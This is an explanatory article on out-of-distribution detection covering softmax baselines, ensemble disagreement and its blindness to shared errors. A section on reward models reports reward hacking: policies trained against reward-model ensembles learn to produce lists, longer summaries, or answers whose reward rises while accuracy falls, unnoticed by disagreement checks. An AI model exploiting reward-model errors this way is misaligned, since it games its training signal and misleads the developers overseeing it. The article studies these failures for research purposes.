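# Out-of-distribution detection: when ensembles, generative models and trained classifiers give reliable warnings

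## What an out-of-distribution detector has to decide

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing when a machine-learning model receives an input unlike the data it learned from. The model returns an answer even for such an input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs and receives a picture of an aeroplane. The classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", so it returns one of them. It may do so with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs, and the user cannot tell this answer from a sound one.

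An out-of-distribution detector computes a number for each input and raises an alarm when the number is too high, so that a person or a slower but safer procedure can take over. Engineers want such detectors in medicine, driving, aviation and robotics. Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, but the term "out-of-distribution detection" is recent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces it to a 2016 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, whose method remains the usual point of comparison.

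### Unfamiliar, wrong and rare

The *predictor* is the model that the detector protects. Its output may be a class, a number or a robot's next movements. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

Under a *covariate shift*, the density of the inputs, p(x), changes, but the right labels still apply, so the probability of a label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Under a *semantic shift*, the inputs belong to classes the predictor never learned, as with the aeroplane, so none of its available answers can be right.

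Semantic shifts can be near or far. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier of apes and bears. A meerkat is near OOD because it is a new animal in a familiar kind of picture, while a house number is far OOD. Near cases are generally harder to detect because the new classes closely resemble the old ones. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also divides covariate shifts into near and far, based on how much the input statistics change.

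How much an input must change to count as OOD is partly a matter of choice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, by increasing amounts. Their neural network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9% as the brightness increased, with no obvious point at which the images became OOD.

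A *tail event* is a rare or extreme case, and it may still belong to the training distribution. Li and colleagues note that an outlier can come from a sparse region of that distribution even when the distribution has not shifted.

Hodge and colleagues' example of a traffic-sign reader shows why these notions need to be kept separate. If a car built for the European market encounters a Chinese sign, the input is unfamiliar. If it encounters a European sign that appears in only a handful of the training images, that is a rare event, which the predictor may or may not get right. If training tuned for the best overall score produced a model that never learned one particular sign, the input is familiar but the output is wrong. Hodge and colleagues group all three cases under a broad heading of OOD, but the remedies differ. More data would help with the rare sign and different training with the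 unlearned one, whereas the Chinese sign is outside what the car was built for.

A detector may have to decide whether an input is unfamiliar, whether an output is wrong, or whether an event is rare. An event's rarity doesn't determine whether the input is unfamiliar or the output is wrong, but it does affect how many false alarms there are for each true alarm.

### Why a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs still misses errors

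Familiarity and correctness combine in four ways, which the cat-and-dog classifier can illustrate.

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A pencil drawing of a cat, labelled "cat" | An aeroplane, labelled "cat" |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs flags the bottom row, while a detector of errors flags the right-hand column. Both flag the aeroplane and neither flags the ordinary cat, but they disagree on everything else.

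Both of the disputed cells occur in practice. The network that Guérin and colleagues examined misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, which are as familiar as inputs can be. Four fifths of the moderately brightened photographs were unfamiliar inputs with correct outputs. In robotics, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) object in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a detector which looks only for unfamiliar inputs raises an alarm in every new situation, including those that the robot's control program can handle. Their own system raises an alarm only when unfamiliar observations coincide with high uncertainty about what to do next.

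Guérin and colleagues measured how much the disagreement matters. They trained two network designs on each of three image datasets and paired each dataset with nine outside sets. Since they knew which images came from outside, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector by flagging exactly those images. They then measured what share of the network's errors it caught. When the outside images showed new classes, the median share was below 93%. It was lower still under covariate shifts and for images deliberately altered to fool the network. In those two settings, the perfect detector also rejected many correct answers.

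Even 93% may overstate how good the detector is, because the figure depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains. If a classifier that errs on 5% of familiar images is tested on 1,000 of them and 1,000 images of new classes, it makes 50 errors on the familiar images and 1,000 on the new ones. A perfect OOD detector then catches 95% of the errors. With only 50 new-class images, the classifier makes 100 errors and the same detector catches half of them.

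*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a more practical test that supports the same conclusion. It studied a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Without a monitor, the network made an error on about 20% of 2,212 test images. The OOD monitor, which was deliberately simple, checked four properties such as brightness and saturation against the range seen in training. It rejected erroneous outputs on 4.1% of the images and correct outputs on 15%. About 21% of the images it rejected therefore contained an error, barely more than the 20% among all images. When the researchers added heavy artificial fog, the monitor caught nearly all the errors, but only by rejecting almost everything, including correct outputs on 66.6% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection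 rate acceptable for conditions that are rare in practice, though an airline might disagree if fog is common at its airports.

### Scores, thresholds and the usual baseline

Nearly all detectors compute a *detector score* s(x) for each input x, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs, and flag the input when s(x) exceeds a threshold. Choosing the threshold is a separate decision from choosing the score. A lower threshold catches more out-of-distribution inputs but also rejects more good answers.

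The baseline score in most studies comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it needs nothing beyond the classifier itself. For each class k a neural classifier computes a raw value z_k, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

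The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities, the one for the class the classifier returns. A low MSP is suspicious, so 1 − MSP can serve as the detector score. Suppose the classifier gives the aeroplane a logit of 2.75 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is then 15.6 / (15.6 + 1), or 0.94, and the detector score is 0.06. The two probabilities have to add up to one, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "neither".

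The invented list below has ten inputs to the cat-and-dog classifier, ordered by score. Six are ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, and four are OOD.

| Input | Score (1 − MSP) | Familiar? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, photograph | 0.01 | yes | right |
| Cat, photograph | 0.02 | yes | right |
| Cat, pencil drawing | 0.03 | no | right |
| Cat, photograph | 0.04 | yes | right |
| Aeroplane | 0.06 | no | wrong |
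| Dog, photograph | 0.08 | yes | right |
| Cat, photograph | 0.15 | yes | right |
| Dog, half hidden | 0.30 | yes | wrong |
| Horse | 0.35 | no | wrong |
| House number | 0.40 | no | wrong |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If only one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore prefer the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance.

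Four OOD inputs and six normal ones make 24 pairs to compare. The drawing outscores two of the normal inputs, the aeroplane three, and the horse and the house number all six each. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.71. The same scores give a different AUROC for detecting errors, which compares the four inputs with wrong outputs against the six with right ones. The aeroplane outscores four of those six and the other three errors outscore all six, which gives 22 of 24 pairs, or 0.92.

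*FPR@95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so a lower value is better. FPR stands for false positive rate, where "positive" means "accepted as normal". With only six normal inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all six, so the threshold has to be 0.30. At that threshold the detector also accepts the drawing and the aeroplane, which are two of the four OOD inputs, so the FPR@95 is 50%.

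Neither measure gives the share of inputs that the system answers rather than declines. This share is the *answer rate*, which papers on selective prediction call coverage. Without a guard, the classifier answers all ten inputs and gets 40% of them wrong. With a threshold of 0.10, it answers six, an answer rate of 60%, and gets only the aeroplane wrong. Removing that last error requires a threshold of 0.05, which lowers the answer rate to 40%. Any comparison of error rates between guards should include their answer rates, because a guard can easily avoid mistakes by declining nearly every input.

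### How good the baseline is, and at what

In Hendrycks and Gimpel's original experiments, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.93 at detecting a classifier's errors on CIFAR-10, and 0.95 at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of landscapes, rooms and other scenes. It did worse when the unfamiliar data were close to the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

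The probabilities are misleading, but a score based on them can still rank inputs well. A classifier of handwritten digits assigned an average confidence of 91% to random noise. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits received even higher confidence.

Later methods have had trouble improving on this. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research traditions on new classes, corrupted images and other sources of failure, and the plain softmax score performed best overall. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still call it the canonical baseline for predicting errors. But it can still perform poorly. With ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, as the training data, Li and colleagues found an average FPR@95 above 60% for MSP and its close relatives. They argue that such scores measure doubt about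 the label rather than whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

Results on one question also do not carry over to the other. Shin and Kim report that methods designed for OOD detection that measure distance in a network's internal features consistently do worse than MSP at predicting errors. Vakhshouri (2026), in *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, found the opposite pattern in a predictor of plasma instabilities in fusion devices. A single score had an AUROC of 0.63 for detecting unfamiliar plasma shapes but 0.86 for detecting the predictor's misses.

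Training methods can also affect OOD detection and error detection differently. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one image classifier in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix version was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD but worse at ranking its own errors on familiar images. They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, one to decide whether the input is in-distribution and, if it is, another to decide whether to trust the label.

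### Three kinds of guard

Apart from MSP, three families of detector have attracted much of the research.

*Ensemble disagreement* scores an input by the spread of outputs across several separately trained versions of the predictor. The intuition is that the training data force the versions to agree on familiar inputs but let them differ on unfamiliar ones.

*Generative likelihood* comes from a second model that learns the distribution of the training inputs, without their labels, and assigns a probability density to each new input. An input unlike the training data should receive a low density, so a low value is suspicious.

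A *trained detector* is a small classifier that learns to separate two kinds of input from examples of each, such as data from inside and outside the predictor's training distribution, or cases where the predictor succeeds and cases where it fails. Training on examples of what it should catch is meant to let it learn the relevant differences directly.

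## How ensemble disagreement is measured, and the errors it cannot see

The average of several models' predictions is often more accurate than a single model's, so engineers combined models into ensembles long before anyone used them to warn of unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, showed that a small ensemble of neural networks could also give useful estimates of uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still treat this method, the *deep ensemble*, as the gold standard for such estimates.

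### Building an ensemble

The first step is to choose a network that outputs a probability distribution. A classifier outputs class probabilities. For a numerical target, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which estimates how noisy the target is for that input. The training loss has to be a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that predicting the true distribution gives the best expected score. The standard log loss for classifiers qualifies.

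The engineer then trains M such networks separately, each on the whole dataset, with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5. They also added slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs, which helped on some datasets but was not essential. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' distributions.

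Starting each network from different weights matters because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. Each training run ends at one of these settings, and the resulting networks can behave differently on other inputs.

Resampling the data is an older way to make members differ. In *bagging*, each member is trained on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the N available. Some examples are drawn several times and others not at all, so each member's training set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging works well for decision trees, but it made Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' neural networks worse, and random starting weights and shuffling the data made the networks differ enough without it.

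Training and running five large networks takes five times as much computation as one, so researchers have looked for ways to build ensembles with less. Dropout switches off random units in a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and runs the same network several times on each input, treating each run as a member. A snapshot ensemble saves several copies of one network during a single training run while the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. In other designs, the members share most of their layers and have only the last ones separate. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the strongest uncertainty estimates come from separate full networks that have settled on different solutions.

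### Measuring the spread

For numerical outputs, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions. If f_m(x) is the prediction of member m and f̄(x) is the average prediction, then

v(x) = Σ_m (f_m(x) − f̄(x))² / (M − 1)

Suppose five members predict temperatures of 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 degrees. The average is 20 and the variance is 2/4, or 0.5. If they predict 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 degrees, the average is still 20 but the variance is 40.

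Each member of a deep ensemble also estimates the noise variance, σ_m². The variance of the ensemble's combined prediction is the average of these estimates plus the variance of the members' means (here with M as the divisor). Researchers call the noise part *aleatoric* uncertainty and the disagreement part *epistemic* uncertainty. More training data should reduce the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part.

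Classifiers need a different measure because their outputs are probabilities. The *entropy* of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If p_m is the distribution from member m and p̄ is the average over members, then

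H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total entropy, and the first term on the right is the mean entropy of the members. The remainder, I, is the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much knowing which member to believe would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. The term is large when members disagree and is zero when they agree (*Variance-Gated Ensembles*, 2026).

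The cat-and-dog classifier gives three simple cases. In the third, the animal is a dog.

| Members' probability of "cat" | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| All 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| All 0.99, wrongly | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first case the average probability is 0.5, so the total entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Each member's prediction is fairly confident, though, with an entropy of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats. The difference of about 0.37 nats comes from their disagreement.

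In the second case every member is undecided. A mutual information of zero is appropriate if the photograph is familiar but blurred, since more training would not make it clearer. But an unfamiliar object might also make every member output 0.5, and then only the total entropy would give a warning. In the third case the members are confidently wrong in the same way. Both measures are close to zero, and so is the baseline score, 1 − MSP.

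The formula splits uncertainty into two kinds, but Gillis and Trappenberg call this split a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either kind depending on the model and the features it uses. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that the entropy measures behave questionably in several settings and that adding the two parts may not be meaningful.

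### Why members may agree away from the data

Using an ensemble to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that its members will disagree where they have no training data, but the training procedure does not guarantee this.

Members of a small ensemble can agree by chance at a point far from any training example, making the ensemble appear confident there. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020) call this "uncertainty collapse" in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*. If the members' predictions at a point are independent and normally distributed, the measured variance falls below a tenth of its true value about 10% of the time with three members and about 2% of the time with five. Adding members would therefore make chance agreement less likely. Jain and colleagues instead change the training, rewarding members for disagreeing on inputs drawn uniformly from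 the whole input space, as long as accuracy on familiar data does not suffer.

Adding members does not help when they all agree for the same reason. Members usually share training data, architecture and training procedure, so they can learn the same misleading pattern. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

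Ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer even on familiar inputs. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end and is smooth at the other. Regularisation, which favours simpler functions during training, kept the networks from following the oscillations, so they were all wrong there but disagreed little. The missed oscillations raised the noise estimates instead, even though that end of the curve had almost no noise. The total variance would therefore have given an engineer some warning, but only because training data in that region had pushed the noise estimates up, and an unfamiliar region has no such data.

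Jiménez and colleagues also found that disagreement understates how much predictions depend on the particular training set. All members of a deep ensemble learn from the same dataset, so their spread reflects only the randomness of training. When the researchers trained networks on 20 separately drawn datasets, with 10 random starts for each, the predictions varied more than the spread of a ten-member deep ensemble indicated. Ensembles trained on resampled data also understated this variation. The researchers therefore advise treating these ensemble estimates as lower bounds.

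Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, argues that one can use labelled data to test whether an ensemble's spread is trustworthy. The test compares the variance of the members' predictions with their average squared distance from the true frequency. Suppose that three members give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a class on a group of inputs. If the class turns up 70% of the time in that group, the average squared distance is 0.0067, the same as the variance. If it turns up only 40% of the time, the average squared distance is 0.097, more than 14 times the variance, and the ensemble fails the test. Hoarau also proves that when an ensemble passes this test everywhere, its spread carries no information about the label beyond what the average already gives, so the spread can't encode a bias. The test is useful for familiar inputs, but passing it on those does not show that the spread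 will be right on kinds of input for which nobody has labels.

### How a shared error cancels out

A little algebra shows why agreement on a wrong answer leaves no trace. Let y be the true value for some input, and write the error of member m as

f_m − y = b + r_m

Here b is the *shared error*, the part that all members have in common. The r_m are independent of one another, with mean zero and variance s². The average prediction has the error b + r̄, where r̄ is the average of the r_m. Subtracting the average from each member's prediction gives

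f_m − f̄ = (b + r_m) − (b + r̄) = r_m − r̄

The expected variance among the M members is s², whatever the value of the shared error b, but the expected squared error of their average prediction is b² + s²/M.

With b = 2, s = 0.1 and M = 5, the expected variance among members is 0.01, or a spread of 0.1. The expected squared error is 4 + 0.01/5 = 4.002, so the prediction is off by about 2, or 20 times the spread. Using 500 members would reduce the expected squared error only to 4.00002 and leave the expected variance at 0.01.

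An older identity links disagreement and error exactly, for any single input and without assumptions about independence. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace it to Krogh and Vedelsby in 1994:

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ_m (f_m − y)² − (1/M) Σ_m (f_m − f̄)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus their disagreement. In the example the expected values are 4.01 − 0.008 = 4.002. (The disagreement is 0.008 instead of 0.01 because this formula divides by M.)

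The members' average squared error equals their disagreement, measured as variance, plus the squared error of their average prediction, so it is at least as large as the disagreement. If the members disagree widely, their errors must be large on average, although their average prediction may still be accurate if those errors cancel. If they disagree little, their errors may be small or large.

Disagreement can still rank inputs usefully if s tends to be larger where b is larger, which may happen when hard inputs increase both kinds of error. For example, *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 for picking out the worst quarter of a physical predictor's one-step errors on familiar situations. But whether s and b rise together on unfamiliar inputs depends on the predictor and the inputs, and we can't determine this from the disagreement alone.

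### Reward models: an optimiser that looks for shared errors

Reward models show what happens when training steers a model towards such errors. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score predicting how much people would like the response. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a language model, called the *policy*, towards responses that score highly.

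If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the policy will learn to produce more of it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It is also a distribution shift, because the policy's responses become less and less like those the reward model learned from.

According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models gave different scores to the same responses even though they were trained on the same data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common rules for combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two are meant to penalise responses on which the models disagree.

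Such penalties do little to correct an error that all the models share. Suppose five reward models all overrate a response by about 2 points, as in the example above with b = 2 and s = 0.1. Their mean score is 2 points too high, and the lowest of the five scores is still about 1.9 points too high if the individual errors are normally distributed.

Averaging works much better when the members make different mistakes. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) built a small simulated world with two rooms, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The training data covered the outer room poorly, and single reward models assigned falsely high rewards there. Some new agents trained from scratch on a single model earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models, each trained on resampled data, lowered the falsely high rewards,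 and every new agent trained on the average did at least as well as the agent whose behaviour had supplied the training data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran a larger test with the T5 language model. They pretrained five versions at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models were nearly equally accurate. On the Reddit summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

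Despite their similar accuracies, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for a dialogue task. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more but tended to overrate the same responses.

The researchers therefore compared two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with separately pretrained members and one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They used each to pick the best of several summaries and counted how often the pick beat a summary from the original policy. With the largest reward models and scores averaged across members, the separately pretrained ensemble's picks won 90% of the time and the fine-tuning ensemble's won 87.3%, compared with 85.3% for an average single model. During reinforcement learning, reward hacking was also most common with single models and rarest with separately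 pretrained ensembles. The judge in these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. Using a separate language model as the judge revealed more reward hacking.

Even the better ensembles failed in some respects. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's outputs were lists. The same happened with three of the five members individually. Summaries from policies trained for quality doubled in length, while those from policies trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the policy had moved to a region where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way, so their disagreement gave no warning.

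Using models from different developers does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with a reward averaged over four evaluators from different model families. The model being trained was one of the four. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

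*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why ensembles of reward models help and why the benefit is limited. If the reward models have no systematic bias, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward of a policy trained on an ensemble of n models shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But models fine-tuned from the same base may have correlated errors, and adding more of them cannot remove the errors they share.

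### What the scores of several evaluators can reveal

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (August 2026) worked out how far correlated errors limit an ensemble of evaluators. They first put all evaluators on a common scale. Each score is then the true quality of the response, plus an offset that depends only on the prompt, plus an error that varies from response to response. The error affects which response to a prompt scores highest, but the offset doesn't.

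If each evaluator's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ, then the variance of the average error is

σ² (1/M + ρ (M − 1)/M)

while the expected disagreement, provided the evaluators' offsets are equal, is

σ² (1 − ρ)

(Afrin and Shihab divide by M when they compute disagreement, which multiplies the second expression by (M − 1)/M.)

As the correlation between the evaluators' errors rises, the variance of their average error increases and their expected disagreement falls. With five evaluators and σ² = 1, uncorrelated errors give an average error with variance 0.2 and an expected disagreement of 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.92 and the expected disagreement is 0.1. A developer who took falling disagreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the ensemble more as its average became less reliable.

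The formulas also show that M evaluators with average correlation ρ are equivalent to M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's tests on real models, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of evaluators would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Their central proof shows that the scores alone can never reveal the shared error. If five evaluators each give a response 8 points, its quality may be 8 and all the scores accurate, or its quality may be 6 and all the scores 2 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. More generally, adding any amount to a response's quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves the scores unchanged. Detecting the shared error requires outside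 information about quality or additional assumptions.

A further result concerns search. If a system generates K responses to a prompt and picks the one with the highest average score, the expected amount by which that score overstates the quality is at most

b̄ + √(2v ln K)

where b̄ is the average offset and v bounds the spread of the average error. For normally distributed errors, v can be the variance computed above. With 32 candidates, no offset and the five evaluators of the earlier example, the bound is 1.2 points for uncorrelated errors and 2.5 points at a correlation of 0.9.

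This bound assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with a suitable variance. It also assumes that the errors keep the same calibration during the search, even when earlier scores influence which responses the system tries next. Afrin and Shihab say that the result does not cover full policy training, where this second condition can fail. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, list-formatted answers spread during that kind of training.

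If an outside check on quality is another noisy evaluator, its noise looks exactly like an error that all the original evaluators share. Two checks with independent errors would solve this, but they may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families as possible checks, and the evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For mathematics, where exact answers provide one reliable check, the researchers derived a guarantee for the selected response. The guarantee was too loose to be informative with 80 pairs of responses, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000.

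Ensembles still helped modestly in these tests. On 120 mathematics problems, choosing answers with five evaluators instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model generating the answers solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt. More elaborate ways of combining the evaluators' scores did not clearly choose better answers than a plain average.

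Disagreement is still useful for finding errors specific to individual evaluators. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation across reward models to flag responses unlike those in the training data. A developer can send these responses to a person for review, but also needs to check some of the responses on which the evaluators agree, particularly the highest-scoring ones, because a policy that exploits a shared error will produce responses of that kind.

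## Tests of ensemble disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have mostly used toy problems with one or two input variables to illustrate the idea that ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the idea on photographs and found that disagreement gave a worse warning than the uncertainty of a single network. Tests on graphs and simulated atoms have produced both failures and successes.

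### Image classifiers

Xia and Bouganis trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 200 classes from ImageNet. They then used nine other datasets, including wildlife photographs, close-ups of textures, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise, to test several scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The table gives averages over the nine datasets.

| Score | FPR@95 (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
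|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 78.8% | 0.835 |
| Entropy of a single network | 62.1% | 0.860 |
| Total entropy of the ensemble | 58.0% | 0.882 |
| Mean entropy of the members | 57.5% | 0.881 |
| Energy of a single network | 47.7% | 0.886 |
| Energy averaged over the ensemble | 43.4% | 0.902 |

Mutual information, which measures only the disagreement between ensemble members, did worst. On the wildlife photographs, it failed to flag 90% of the out-of-distribution images, compared with 59% for the entropy of a single network. The ensemble's total entropy did better than the single network's entropy, but the members' mean entropy, which leaves out disagreement, did just as well as the total.

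Unfamiliar images usually made every member of the ensemble unsure, and members that are all unsure cannot disagree much. Suppose two versions of a cat-and-dog classifier give an aeroplane probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 of being a cat. The total entropy is at its maximum of 0.693 nats, but the mutual information, which measures disagreement, is only 0.020. For a half-hidden cat, the same two versions might output 0.99 and 0.8, which gives a total entropy of 0.336 nats and a mutual information of 0.058. The aeroplane is therefore more suspicious than the cat by total entropy, but less suspicious by mutual information.

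The result was reversed on one of the nine collections, ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best score. ImageNet-O consists of out-of-distribution images that a trained ResNet had classified with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were individually confident about these images, which made greater disagreement between them possible. Disagreement may therefore catch some unfamiliar inputs that a single network classifies with high confidence, even though it does poorly on average.

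The *energy* score in the table uses the logits directly, as −ln Σ_k exp(z_k). Logits of 2.75 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12.75 and 10, but the first pair has an energy of −2.8 and the second −12.8. Higher energy is more suspicious, so the score flags inputs whose logits are all low. Averaging the score over five networks improved detection further. Xia and Bouganis explain this gain by treating each network as a detector that makes its own mistakes, some of which cancel when several detectors are averaged. Their explanation does not rely on disagreement between the networks.

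Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested ensembles under covariate shift, using photographs that came from another source or had added blur or fog. They trained five copies each of ten kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As expected, the variance among members was higher on the shifted images, but so was their average uncertainty. When the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure, any differences in variance were small or statistically insignificant. Disagreement among the members therefore adds almost nothing to their average uncertainty as a sign that an image has shifted.

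The same researchers used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, to compare an ensemble of four small networks (ResNet-18) with one larger network (WideResNet-18-4). Both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected set of similar images. Both also improved on a single small network for much the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new set.

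Abe and colleagues conclude from this comparison that disagreement estimates how much a more capable network would improve the prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, which links disagreement to squared error, also holds for the Brier score, so the variance among members measures how much averaging helps on each image, and a larger network helps on the same images. This estimate can be useful, but it doesn't measure unfamiliarity, since a larger cat-and-dog classifier would still mislabel the aeroplane.

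Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a dependable way to improve a classifier, because training one network to match an ensemble can be difficult. But they object to treating disagreement between ensemble members as a special source of information about distribution shifts.

### More training data can weaken the warning

Some researchers think of a deep ensemble as approximating a Bayesian calculation. The Bayesian calculation replaces the ensemble's handful of trained networks with a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the *posterior*, which favours weights that fit the data. The spread of predictions under the posterior measures epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues used a version of this approach that needs little computation to study what happens as the amount of familiar data grows.

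One experiment trained a new last layer on features that a ResNet-18 had learned from ImageNet, to sort images into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. It approximated the posterior over that layer's weights by a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights (the Laplace approximation). With more training images, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until detection was close to that of a single network with the best-fitting weights.

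Suppose a model with one weight, w, predicts y = wx, where the noise in y has variance 1 and w has variance 1 before any data arrive. Each training example with x = 1 adds 1 to the precision of w (one divided by the variance of w), so after n such examples the variance of w is 1/(1 + n). This remaining uncertainty about w adds x²/(1 + n) to the variance of a prediction at x.

| Training examples | Variance due to w at x = 1 | Variance due to w at x = 10 | Total variance at x = 1 | Total variance at x = 10 |
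|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.001 | 1.1 |

With nine examples, the total variance is ten times higher at the unfamiliar input than at the familiar one, but with 999 examples it is only about 10% higher. The calculation is correct in both cases, because the data eventually determine w almost exactly, but an input of 10 is just as unlike the training data with 999 examples as with nine.

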